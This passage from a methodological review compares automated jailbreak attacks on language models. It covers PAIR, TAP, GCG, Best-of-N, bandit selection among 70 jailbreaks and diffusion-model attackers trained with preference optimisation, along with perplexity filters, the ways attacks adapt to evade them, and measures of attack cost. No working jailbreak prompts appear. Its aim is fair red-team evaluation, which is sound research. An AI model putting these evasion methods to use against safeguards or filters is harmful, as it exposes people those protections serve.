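The detailed feedback probably doesn't explain all of JSB's lead. With only five target calls, JSB was already 12 to 14 points ahead of the best rival on three of the open models. If the six conversations take turns, each had sent at most one prompt by then, so no prompt could have benefited from feedback. Some of the lead may come from the strategies JSB starts with. Some may also come from how it chooses its final prompt. JSB submits the attempt that Jev scored highest, and separate judges then decide whether it succeeded,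 so a better judge inside the loop can raise the success rate even if the prompts themselves don't improve.

This approach adds little overhead, since one Jev call per reply answers all the questions. But the judge's threshold affects the number of target calls, because JSB stops when a reply scores above a set value of m. When Tan and colleagues raised this value from 0.5 to 0.8, average success on the five open models rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, while the average number of calls nearly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.0. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 calls without improving success further.

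### Reusing what worked before

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every behaviour. An attacker with many behaviours to test can instead carry information from one to the next.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice among 70 known jailbreaks as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn by playing which of several slot machines pays best. The attacker starts out equally likely to choose any of the 70. For each training request, they draw one jailbreak, try it and observe only whether it worked. An algorithm such as EXP3 then makes jailbreaks that worked more likely to be drawn again. With enough requests, the success rate approaches that of the single best jailbreak, even though the attacker did not know at the start which one that was.

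After this exploration, the attacker can draw one jailbreak per new request and send it once. Shukla and colleagues report success rates as high as 97%, averaged over 15 open models. Few attacks could use fewer calls on the test requests themselves. But the training set had 9,036 requests and the test set 1,239, so at one call per training request, exploration adds about seven calls per test request. With only ten behaviours to test, it would add about 900 calls for each. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every training request would still have taken far more calls, over 630,000 in total.

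Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe an attack that keeps a bank of successful prompts and strategies for later attacks to draw on. The paper reports an average query count up to 7.9 times lower than that of earlier black-box attacks. Attacks on the first behaviours in a test have little or nothing to draw on, so such a saving can depend on how many behaviours the attacker tests and in what order.

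Reuse also helps Best-of-N. Hughes and colleagues added a fixed prefix, built from replies to earlier attacks, to every request. By itself, the prefix worked on only 6.3% of behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random variation, it cut the number of attempts needed for 74% success from 6,000 to 274. However, the attacker must first obtain those earlier replies, and the prefix contains 100 examples, so the model processes far more text in each of the 274 attempts than in an ordinary one.

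### Training the attacker in advance

An attacker can train a model to write jailbreak prompts instead of storing ones that have worked. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduces one such method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO's attacker model is a diffusion language model, which starts from blank positions and fills them in over several steps rather than writing from left to right. Given a behaviour, it generates a 32-token prompt.

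In each training cycle, the attacker model writes prompts for many behaviours, the target answers them and a judge scores the answers. The team then pairs a prompt that drew a high-scoring answer, p⁺, with one that drew a low-scoring answer, p⁻. They train the attacker model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average of

−log σ( β [ log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

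Here π is the probability that the current attacker model gives a prompt, and π₀ is the probability that it gave the prompt before training. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the model favours the better prompt over the worse one more strongly than it did before training. The next cycle uses prompts from the improved model, so it can succeed on behaviours where all earlier prompts failed. Training changes only the attacker model, so it doesn't require the target's gradients.

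The team trained on 60 behaviours and tested on 40 others. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, IHO succeeded on 72% of the held-out behaviours. The next-best attack, which uses the same diffusion model without this training, succeeded on 25%. On ordinary Llama 3, IHO succeeded on 80% and Best-of-N on 72%, a difference of about three behaviours out of 40.

These figures are for up to 512 target calls per behaviour, so they don't show that a trained attacker succeeds in a handful of attempts. However, the team found that on Qwen2.5-7B, IHO achieved more in 100 attempts than its rivals did in 500. Counting only the calls on held-out behaviours also leaves out the calls, judge scores and computation used in training. Training happens once, so the amount per behaviour falls each time the attacker reuses the trained model.

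An attacker model can be trained on a surrogate without any calls to the target. One trained against Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of the held-out behaviours on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an API with its own filter, when it had 128 attempts at each behaviour. An automatic judge produced this figure, and a human check lowered it. The approach worked less well when the surrogate and the target differed greatly in robustness. Attacker models trained on weakly defended surrogates had little success against stronger targets, and those trained on strong surrogates also lost some of their success against weak targets.

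### How these searches fail

If the target answers every prompt with the same refusal, every prompt gets the same score, and a search that learns from replies has to guess how to revise its prompts. This may help explain why PAIR succeeded on only 4% of behaviours on Llama 2 and on none on Claude 2. JSB scores any plain refusal close to zero, so it can do little against such a target except switch strategies. IHO has nothing to train on if no prompt scores better than another.

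The GLM experiment may be an example of this problem. An attacker model trained on GLM succeeded on 85% of behaviours when attacking GLM, and the one trained on Qwen did slightly better. The IHO paper suggests that Qwen, which is easier to break, may have given the attacker more successes to learn from early in training. But the difference is only three behaviours, so it could also be due to chance.

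Other methods depend less on the replies. TriageFuzz uses the surrogate for guidance, and grey-box search can track changes in a probability even when the refusal stays the same. Best-of-N uses no guidance, so uniform refusals don't misdirect its search, but it still works only if the target occasionally complies.

The attacker model can also limit an attack's success, since its own safety training may make it refuse to write the prompts. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, success on Vicuna was 69%, compared with 88% when they used Mixtral, a smaller open model. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was harder to keep to the required output format. TAP can fail in a similar way when its evaluator refuses to read harmful text.

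Even a cooperative attacker model may drift from the original request, softening it until the target readily answers because the prompt has become harmless. TAP's filter is meant to catch this. Shukla and colleagues have their judge compare each reply with the original request instead of the altered prompt, which also guards against counting an answer to a different question as a success.

An attack can depend heavily on how capable its attacker model is. Tan and colleagues ran four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with ten target calls per behaviour, first with Mixtral as the attacker model and then with the weaker Vicuna-13B. One of the attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, discovers strategies and stores them for reuse.

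| Attack | Success with Mixtral | Success with Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 37% |
| TAP | 76% | 32% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 25% |
| JSB | 86% | 78% |

Published success rates for PAIR and TAP depend on the attacker model, and changing it can reverse which attack does better even when the target, the behaviours and the number of target calls stay the same. TAP beat PAIR by 19 points with Mixtral as the attacker model but lost to it by 5 with Vicuna. JSB's success rate fell by only 8 points when the attacker model changed, perhaps because its fixed strategies and detailed feedback leave less for that model to work out. TriageFuzz was similarly stable: its success rate typically moved by about three points when Chen and colleagues changed its attacker model.

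## Limiting what the attacker may change

If one jailbreak attack succeeds more often than another, its search may be better, or it may have had more freedom to change the text. A perturbation limit gives every attack the same freedom. Researchers who attack image classifiers agreed on such a limit early, but those who attack language models have not.

### Why a distance works for images

An image is a list of numbers, so subtraction measures how far an altered image x′ is from the original x. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε = 8/255 of its full range, which people can hardly see:

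‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any one pixel. Other versions count the altered pixels or add up the changes.

Once a distance is defined, an attack's success rate at ε is the share of images for which it finds a misclassified version within distance ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 image attacks in 102 implementations this way. It capped the number of forward and backward passes and scored each attack on its whole curve of success rate against ε, so no attack could benefit from a favorable choice of ε.

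A small distance also keeps the test meaningful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, because the right answer has changed too. Keeping the distance small roughly guarantees that the right answer stays the same. Jailbreaks don't need this guarantee, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever prompt produced it.

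Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that attackers gain little by hiding their changes, because nobody reads most prompts before the model does. They propose limiting the number of model evaluations instead of the changes to the text. A limit on the text can still represent a real obstacle, such as a filter, or make results comparable, two purposes that Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

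### Why text has no equivalent

Two different sentences are always distinguishable, and the number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" replaces only four letters but alters the meaning. The paper's misspelled version takes nine edits, but a reader can still recover the original line. A full paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

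Morris and colleagues also showed that a loose limit can distort a comparison. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that fool text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it accepted looser synonyms. When both attacks had to meet the same standard, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often. Tightening TextFooler's limits to match human judgements of meaning, and adding a grammar check, cut its success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

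### Length and position

The simplest limit for jailbreaks is a maximum suffix length. It rules out long role-play templates and prompts padded with examples, and it favours token-level searches such as GCG, which can work with only a few tokens. The limit chosen also affects the success rate. *LARGO* (2025), which introduces an attack that writes readable suffixes, reports that success on Llama 2 rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300.

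Letting the attacker add more tokens does not always help when a second limit applies. Jain and colleagues penalised GCG for unnatural text and got 34% success with five-token suffixes, 52% with ten and 32% with twenty. The position of the tokens can matter too, so *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) optimises GCG tokens for the front or the end of the prompt and then tests them in both places.

A suffix limit does not naturally apply to an attack that rewrites the request. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) therefore tests only ten-token suffixes, on the grounds that free rewriting would not be comparable. This keeps the comparison clean but leaves out rewriting attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models to resist 20-token suffixes and then attacked them with PAIR, which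 rewrites the request. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to about 50% on Vicuna and from 71% to about 25% on Qwen2.5, and training on longer suffixes brought little further protection. A model that resists every suffix within the limit may therefore still be vulnerable to rewriting.

### Number of edits

An edit limit applies to all changes anywhere in the text. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. An edit limit favours misspellings and word swaps because they take few edits. A 20-token suffix takes roughly 80 edits at four characters per token, and a PAIR prompt can take hundreds even if it reads like an ordinary request.

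A few edits can reverse the meaning of a text, so a limit on edits is not enough on its own. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, combines a maximum Levenshtein distance with three other checks. The altered command must be valid language, must not name the attacker's goal and must still express the original task. The study's definition also settles details that could change the count. For example, replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks like it counts as an edit.

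### Similarity of meaning

To limit changes in meaning directly, testers usually turn the original and modified prompts into vectors with an embedding model and compute the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The attack may use only prompts that score above some threshold.

These scores handle negation badly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as closer to the original, and the ninth scored the two equally. The problem was milder across a larger set of sentences, where the models rated the paraphrase as closer in 77% of the cases that people had judged nearly equivalent. In the other 23%, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the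 negation.

Morris and colleagues recommend asking people whether an attack's changes preserve the meaning, rather than whether the two sentences are similar, because readers may call sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree" that the meaning is preserved, people rated TextFooler's changes 3.28 on average and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

In a jailbreak test, a similarity limit keeps the attack from turning the original request into a harmless question. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) uses one for this reason when it replaces words. The limit favours local edits over role-play, because putting a long story around a request can change the prompt's vector a lot even if the request itself is intact.

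### Fixed surroundings

A chat template adds markers to the text a chat model receives, separating the system prompt, the user's turn and the model's reply. On a hosted service, the company controls the template, but anyone running an open-weight model can alter or delete it. They can also write the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling.

Changing the chat template is itself an attack. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) searches for templates that make a model comply, and compares its results with an earlier method that deletes the template or substitutes another model's. Fixing the template and the system prompt, and banning prefilling, excludes these methods and favours attacks that work through the user's message alone. These restrictions are right for testing a hosted chatbot, but a test under them understates what someone with the weights could do.

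Leaving the template out can raise or lower an attack's success rate, depending on the model. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding it lowered success on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it on Qwen3-4B. System prompts also affect some models more than others. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidance, greatly reduced the success of an attack that edits the model's weights. Changing the system prompt made little difference on Qwen models. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same template and system prompt for every attack and report them.

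### Fluency and perplexity

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a defender can look for text that a language model finds improbable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x₁…xₙ) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all n tokens. This is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A perplexity of 100 means that the text is as surprising, on average, as a series of random draws from 100 equally likely tokens.

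Perplexity is easy to compute with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. Suppose a four-token phrase contains three pairs with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Their product is 1/1,000,000, and the cube root of 1,000,000 is 100, so the perplexity is 100. If the last pair had a probability of one in a billion instead, the perplexity would be 10,000.

A perplexity limit blocks random-looking suffixes and favours prompts written by people or language models. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, and almost no GCG prompt passed. The same kind of limit does little against fluent text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a perplexity filter on role-play and similar jailbreaks and found no detections in 3,000 records. Those records come from only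 100 prompts, each scored at five thresholds for six models, but one would expect ordinary prose to pass the filter.

Attackers can also make an optimised suffix fluent. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a method whose suffixes average 3.16 tokens and often read as ordinary phrases, which a perplexity filter doesn't flag.

*LatentBreak* (2025) points out that when perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, a long, fluent template can hide a short burst of nonsense. For example, if 380 tokens of a 400-token prompt have a perplexity of 10 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the overall perplexity is only about 14. Checking short windows of text separately closes this loophole.

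The threshold also depends on which model's probabilities the filter uses. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calculates perplexity with the target model, known as self-perplexity, and sets each model's threshold so that 90% of ordinary user requests pass. The threshold is 245 for Mistral-7B and 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a prompt that scores 400 on both models would pass only the Qwen2.5-7B filter.

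### The N-gram threat model

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one fluency limit for all targets. A threat model defines what the attacker can do and is trying to achieve. This one allows a single message to the target, fixes the chat template and system prompt, bans prefilling and requires the text to pass a bigram filter.

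1. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code.

2. The probability of token b after token a is the count of the pair ab divided by the count of a. They added one to every pair's count so that an unseen pair would not have a probability of zero.

3. They slide an eight-token window along the prompt and compute the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it.

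4. The prompt fails if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that passes 99.9% of natural text.

The limit is lenient, because a window fails only if it contains several very rare pairs. For it to fail, the product of its seven probabilities must fall below about 10⁻³². If six of the pairs each have a probability of 1/100, the seventh would need a probability below 10⁻²⁰, which is far lower than counts from a trillion tokens can produce.

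Boreiko and colleagues chose token pairs and a window of eight partly because this combination detected the most suffixes in a sample of 95 GCG suffixes. Longer sequences worked worse, since even natural text contains many five- and six-token sequences that are not in the corpus.

### Adapting an attack before judging it

The experiment covered five attacks, ten open models and 300 behaviours from HarmBench. One attack was PRS, a random search guided by token probabilities, like LAA. Without the filter, PRS succeeded on 89% of behaviours on average and GCG on 28%. When Boreiko and colleagues applied the filter to the finished prompts, PRS fell to zero on every model and GCG to about 1%. (The paper prints a GCG average of 0.09, but that is the sum of its ten rows, whose mean is 0.009.)

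These near-zero rates are poor evidence of how well the two attacks can work within the limit, because neither search took the limit into account. Boreiko and colleagues therefore built the filter into the search. Adapted GCG shortlists only replacement tokens that pass the filter. Adapted PRS draws from the 100,000 most common token pairs and keeps a change only if it passes the filter and lowers the loss. Average success recovered to 82% for PRS and 24% for GCG, which is 7 and 4 points lower than without the limit.

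On some targets, the loss was larger than the average. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, PRS fell from 82% to 63%. The median perplexity of its suffixes dropped from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold, but the text was still gibberish. A stricter threshold, which passed only 95% of natural text, had more effect. With it, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on this model in a test on 50 behaviours.

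An adapted attack that fails may only show that the adaptation was poor. Jain and colleagues had tried to adapt GCG in 2023 by adding perplexity to its loss:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl

Here L_target is the ordinary attack loss, L_ppl measures how improbable the text is, and α sets the balance between them. Raising α made prompts more fluent but soon made the attack fail. At α = 0.1, the highest value at which the attack still worked, only 20% of prompts passed a windowed filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that the defence worked even against a white-box attacker, at least with the search methods then available.

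Boreiko and colleagues instead had PRS discard any candidate that failed Llama 2's own windowed perplexity filter, and the attack succeeded on 62% of 50 behaviours. The two experiments used different attacks and targets, so how the attacks were adapted may not fully explain the difference in results. But the later result shows that the early failure does not generalise to all perplexity filters.

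A fair comparison also requires similar effort in adapting each attack to the limit. Boreiko and colleagues tried several adaptations of every method and reported the best, but they chose the one for PRS after consulting its developers. This probably didn't distort the comparison much, because the limit barely reduced the success of attacks that already produced fluent text, so better adaptations could have helped them little. PAIR's average success rate, for example, was 13% with and without the limit.

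### Is a bigram model better than a language model?

Boreiko and colleagues object to using a language model's perplexity as the limit because it can't be compared across targets, is hard to interpret, takes a lot of compute, and is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, since it comes from a neural network.

The first objection holds for self-perplexity, as the thresholds of 245 and 536 show, but not if testers use one fixed language model to score prompts for every target.

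Bigrams are easier to interpret because a tester can look up exactly which pairs made a prompt fail and where similar pairs occur. Boreiko and colleagues found that the successful GCG prompts on Llama 2 contained pairs typical of Reddit unusually often.

The third objection also applies to bigrams, because they capture only neighbouring tokens and adapted PRS exploits this limitation. The attack's suffixes on Llama 2 had a median perplexity of 56,338 when Llama 2 itself scored them. Boreiko and colleagues set the self-perplexity limit at 5,000 for the same 99.9% pass rate, so most of these suffixes would probably fail that filter.

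Whether a filter that takes less compute to attack is better depends on the filter's purpose. On 50 behaviours, PRS reached 62% against both windowed filters, but the median attack took about 4.5 times as many FLOPs against self-perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues say this gives a false sense of security, because a defence may look robust only until attackers use more compute. For comparing attacks, the filter that takes less compute is clearly preferable. A defender may still welcome the extra compute, and Jain and colleagues count a large increase in the compute an attacker needs as a benefit.

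The bigram counts are also biased towards English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 29% of them in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English. They attribute this mainly to complex word forms, but the filter rejected only 1% in Russian, which they class as a complex language, and none in Chinese or Korean. The way the tokenizer splits each script may matter more. In a multilingual test, this limit would penalise some attacks for their language, so testers would need a separate threshold for each language.

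## Choosing the unit of cost

Two attacks with the same freedom to change the text can still require very different amounts of effort, so a fair comparison also needs a limit on effort. No single unit measures all the resources an attacker uses, and what each unit measures depends partly on the attacker's access to the target.

| Unit | With white-box access | With grey-box or black-box access |
|---|---|---|
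| Target calls | Misses nearly all the work, since the search runs on the attacker's own copy | Shows how much access the attack needs, but omits the attacker model and the judge |
| Iterations | Compares versions of one algorithm, if each round does similar work | A round may make one call or dozens |
| Attacker-model calls | Often zero | Shows the work of writing prompts, but ignores the attacker model's size |
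| Tokens | Misses gradients, and misses candidates unless the tester counts their tokens too | Shows the length of calls, but treats small and large models alike |
| FLOPs | Covers search, replies and judging on one scale | Unknown for a closed target |
| Wall-clock time | Depends on hardware and software | Also depends on the provider's speed and rate limits |
| Money | Depends on the price of computing | Shows what the attacker pays at current prices, but usually omits labour |

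### Target calls and attacker-model calls

Every black-box attack has to call the target, and a tester can count the calls exactly. He et al. count one call for every response the target generates, including refusals, responses that a filter blocks and responses generated while the attack warms up. If one API request returns five independent responses, they count five calls. They record calls to the attacker model separately.

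Counting target calls can rank attacks in the opposite order from counting attacker calls. ReNeLLM has an attacker model rewrite the request, then places it inside a scenario such as a coding task. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 60% success with a budget of one target call per behaviour, but averaged 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM makes more attacker calls because it checks each rewrite with a filter and tries again if the prompt no longer looks harmful. Neither count includes the filter's own calls.

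Which attack is cheaper depends on the relative price of attacker and target calls. PAIR makes about one attacker call per target call in this set-up, so it probably used about seven of its 13 target calls on average. If so, ReNeLLM is cheaper overall only if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. If testers report both counts, readers can apply their own prices.

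Some papers add target calls and attacker calls together. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own attack and 35.3 for PAIR. Both totals include attacker calls but not judge calls, and the 7.9 also includes calls to a small model that repairs badly formatted output. Readers can't compare these figures with a count of target calls alone.

When an attacker has white-box access, the number of queries to the target model is a poor measure of effort. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (Pramanik, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that switches off selected attention heads and adds a vector to the model's internal state. It makes about two queries per success, while its closest rival makes seven or eight. But it also needs 32 further internal passes through the model per success to find out which heads matter. The paper reports these passes separately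 because the query count omits them.

### Iterations as a measure of cost

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that falls as an attack makes more target calls, because each call gives the provider another chance to detect it. A failure scores 0. A success that takes K calls after the first scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where N is the most extra calls allowed. An immediate success therefore scores 1, and a success that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8.

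In their experiments, however, Menon and Cheng use GCG's iteration number as K, although no provider observes GCG's search. They also allow GCG 250 iterations and PAIR 20, so using the full allowance incurs the same penalty for either attack.

PAIR's score on each of the three models is exactly 0.8 times its ordinary success rate. This can happen only if every success receives the full penalty, which is consistent with Menon and Cheng's statement that PAIR used all 20 iterations. PAIR's larger discount therefore doesn't show how early it found its successes.

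### Tokens, time and money

Counting tokens accounts for the length of calls. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of the attacker model, the target and the judge. Some models also produce reasoning that the user never sees, so the paper takes those token counts from the provider's usage statistics. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) separates the tokens spent on running attacks from those spent on deciding which attack to try next. It also reports how much of the scheduler's input came from a cache, which matters because providers often charge less for cached input.

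Comparing attacks by tokens can give a different result from comparing them by calls. PAIR made fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM in He and colleagues' test, but *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) found that PAIR used far more tokens per query. The two experiments used different settings, but PAIR's growing conversation history would make its attacker calls longer.

A token total counts input and output tokens equally, but providers charge different prices for them. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek R1 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attack that uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 0.4 cents. One that uses 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs about 2.2 cents, although both total 11,000 tokens.

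The same paper shows how heavily running time depends on equipment. Its attack takes about 3 minutes and 10 seconds, including three calls to a helper model on the attacker's own processor at about 50 seconds each and three API calls at about 10 seconds each. A faster processor would make the attack look much more efficient without changing the method.

Money is easier to relate to a real attacker's budget. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the price of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous domains. They tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques on each model. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give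 only a lower bound on the price for those models.

These prices don't include the work of building the toolkit or the value of knowing how to use it. On Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts put together. An expert would therefore need far fewer attempts, but the dollar figure doesn't include the expert's time. The figure also depends on API prices, so if a provider halved them, its model would become cheaper to break even though its safeguards had not changed.

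### Counting FLOPs

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's compute in FLOPs. A forward pass takes about 2 × N × L FLOPs, where N is the number of model parameters and L is the number of tokens. A backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4 × N × L.

They apply this rule to GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, an attack that wraps the request in a randomly chosen template such as a role-play or an encoding. If T stands for the target, A for the attacker model and J for the judge, one step of each attack costs:

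JailBroken: 2 N_T L_reply + 2 N_J L_J

PAIR: the cost of JailBroken + 2 N_A L_A

GCG: (128 + 3) × 2 N_T L_prompt + 2 N_T L_reply + 2 N_J L_J

The 128 in the last line is the number of candidate suffixes, a quarter of the 512 in the original GCG. The 3 is the computation for the gradient, measured in forward passes. The backward pass is equivalent to two, and the extra work of handling discrete tokens adds one.

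Suppose the target has 7 billion parameters, the prompt is 100 tokens long and the reply 250. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens. In TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), one GCG step then costs:

- 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 183 for the candidates and the gradient
- 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 for the reply
- 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 for the judge

The GCG step takes about 219 TFLOPs in total. A single template attempt takes 35.5 TFLOPs, for only the reply and the judge, so the GCG step uses about six times as much compute. If the tester leaves out the judge, the GCG step uses 53 times as much.

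Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's typical input as 2,000 tokens, which seems too high. In their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, JailBroken reached 50% success at an average of 22.8 TFLOPs per behaviour, less than a single attempt should take if the judge reads 2,000 tokens. They cut the judge's input to 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the reply, so the 2,000 may be a count of characters. An input of about 500 tokens would fit their results better. Judging it would take 8 TFLOPs, and a GCG step would then use about 17 times as much compute as a template attempt.

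The judge also affects one of the paper's main findings. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, the computation needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model is much better protected against attacks that need a lot of computation than against those that need little. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of GCG's increase follows from the formula. JailBroken's computation rose less partly because the judge, which accounts for much of it, stayed the same size. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence for their conclusion. GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73%, while JailBroken's fell only from 99% to 94%.

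The rule can also reveal errors in published figures. Pramanik and colleagues report 0.53 TFLOPs per success for their attack on a 70-billion-parameter model. That model needs about 0.14 TFLOPs per token, so 0.53 TFLOPs is enough for fewer than four tokens. The attack generates replies of up to 128 tokens and also makes 32 internal passes, so the actual compute per success must be far higher.

*Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) counts both the prompt and the reply when the target generates text, while Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula counts only the reply. The difference is small for a one-line request but large for a prompt padded with 100 examples.

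Beyer and colleagues also show that the choice of unit can change which attack looks best. On Llama 3.1 8B, they estimate that one GCG step takes 330 TFLOPs and one 256-token reply takes 3.8. With the compute for one more step, an attacker could draw about 87 replies to the current prompt, any of which might be harmful. By drawing many replies instead of one, Beyer and colleagues matched ordinary GCG with about 137 times fewer FLOPs. Their FLOP count leaves out judging the replies. On a closed target, each reply would also be a target call, so a method that saves FLOPs could quickly use up a limited number of calls.

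### Searching on one model and attacking another

A transfer attack uses compute on a surrogate model and queries to the target, which belong in different units. Running GCG's usual 256,000 candidate evaluations on an open 7-billion-parameter surrogate, at 100 tokens per evaluation, takes about 360,000 TFLOPs, or about an hour on a processor that sustains 100 TFLOPs per second. The resulting suffix may then work on a closed target in a single query.

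Both figures are correct. The count of one call is useful to a provider that wants to know how many chances it has to notice the attack, and the figure of 360,000 TFLOPs is useful for working out what equipment the attacker must have.

Searching for suffixes on a smaller surrogate model reduces the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues built suffixes on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where a search step takes about one-sixteenth of the computation, and tried them on a model with 8 billion. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench behaviours and 6% of those in JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. Success rose quickly and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that more computation would not help. But their searches ran for only ten steps, so the results are weak evidence about searches of the usual length.

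### FLOPs or target calls?

The main argument for FLOPs is that they put gradient steps, attacker calls and judging on one scale, whatever hardware the tester uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare FLOPs to the "work factor" in computer security, the computation needed to break a system. They argue that other measures, such as energy, time and money, can be calculated from FLOPs with a conversion factor that depends on the hardware or contract.

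He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider knows how many FLOPs a closed model uses, so a tester has to estimate them. They also argue that resources are not interchangeable. Two attacks that use the same number of FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider's monitoring, and providers restrict calls rather than FLOPs.

Their objections are convincing for closed targets, where the provider runs the model and the attacker pays a listed price that need not be proportional to FLOPs. Even on the attacker's own hardware, FLOPs are only a rough guide to time and energy. Beyer and colleagues note that text-generation software is highly optimised, so a FLOP spent on generating a reply probably takes less of both than a FLOP spent on other parts of an attack.

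Counting calls to the target model can't rank white-box attacks, and it favours any method that moves its work outside the target model. He et al. acknowledge that their count leaves out tokens, API prices and the labour of writing templates.

The best unit is therefore the resource that limits the attacker. Computation usually limits white-box attacks on an open model, so FLOPs are the better choice, with the judge's share listed separately. For a closed target, testers should cap target calls and also report attacker calls or tokens. A transfer attack needs separate figures for the FLOPs used on the surrogate and the calls to the target, because a combined total would hide how much of each the attack used. Testers can plot success against the chosen unit, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do with FLOPs and He and colleagues do with ASR@B.

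### Calls that trigger a flag

A count of target calls treats all calls as equally costly, but a call that the provider flags as a violation may cost the attacker an account. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, studied this problem for attacks on image classifiers, such as those that detect explicit pictures. They define

total cost = c* × flagged queries + unflagged queries

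where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one.

They give the example of the social network X, where a user may post 2,400 times a day and loses the account after about ten violations. Suppose an attacker opens a new account whenever they reach either limit. A flagged post then uses a tenth of an account and an unflagged post uses 1/2,400, so c* is 240.

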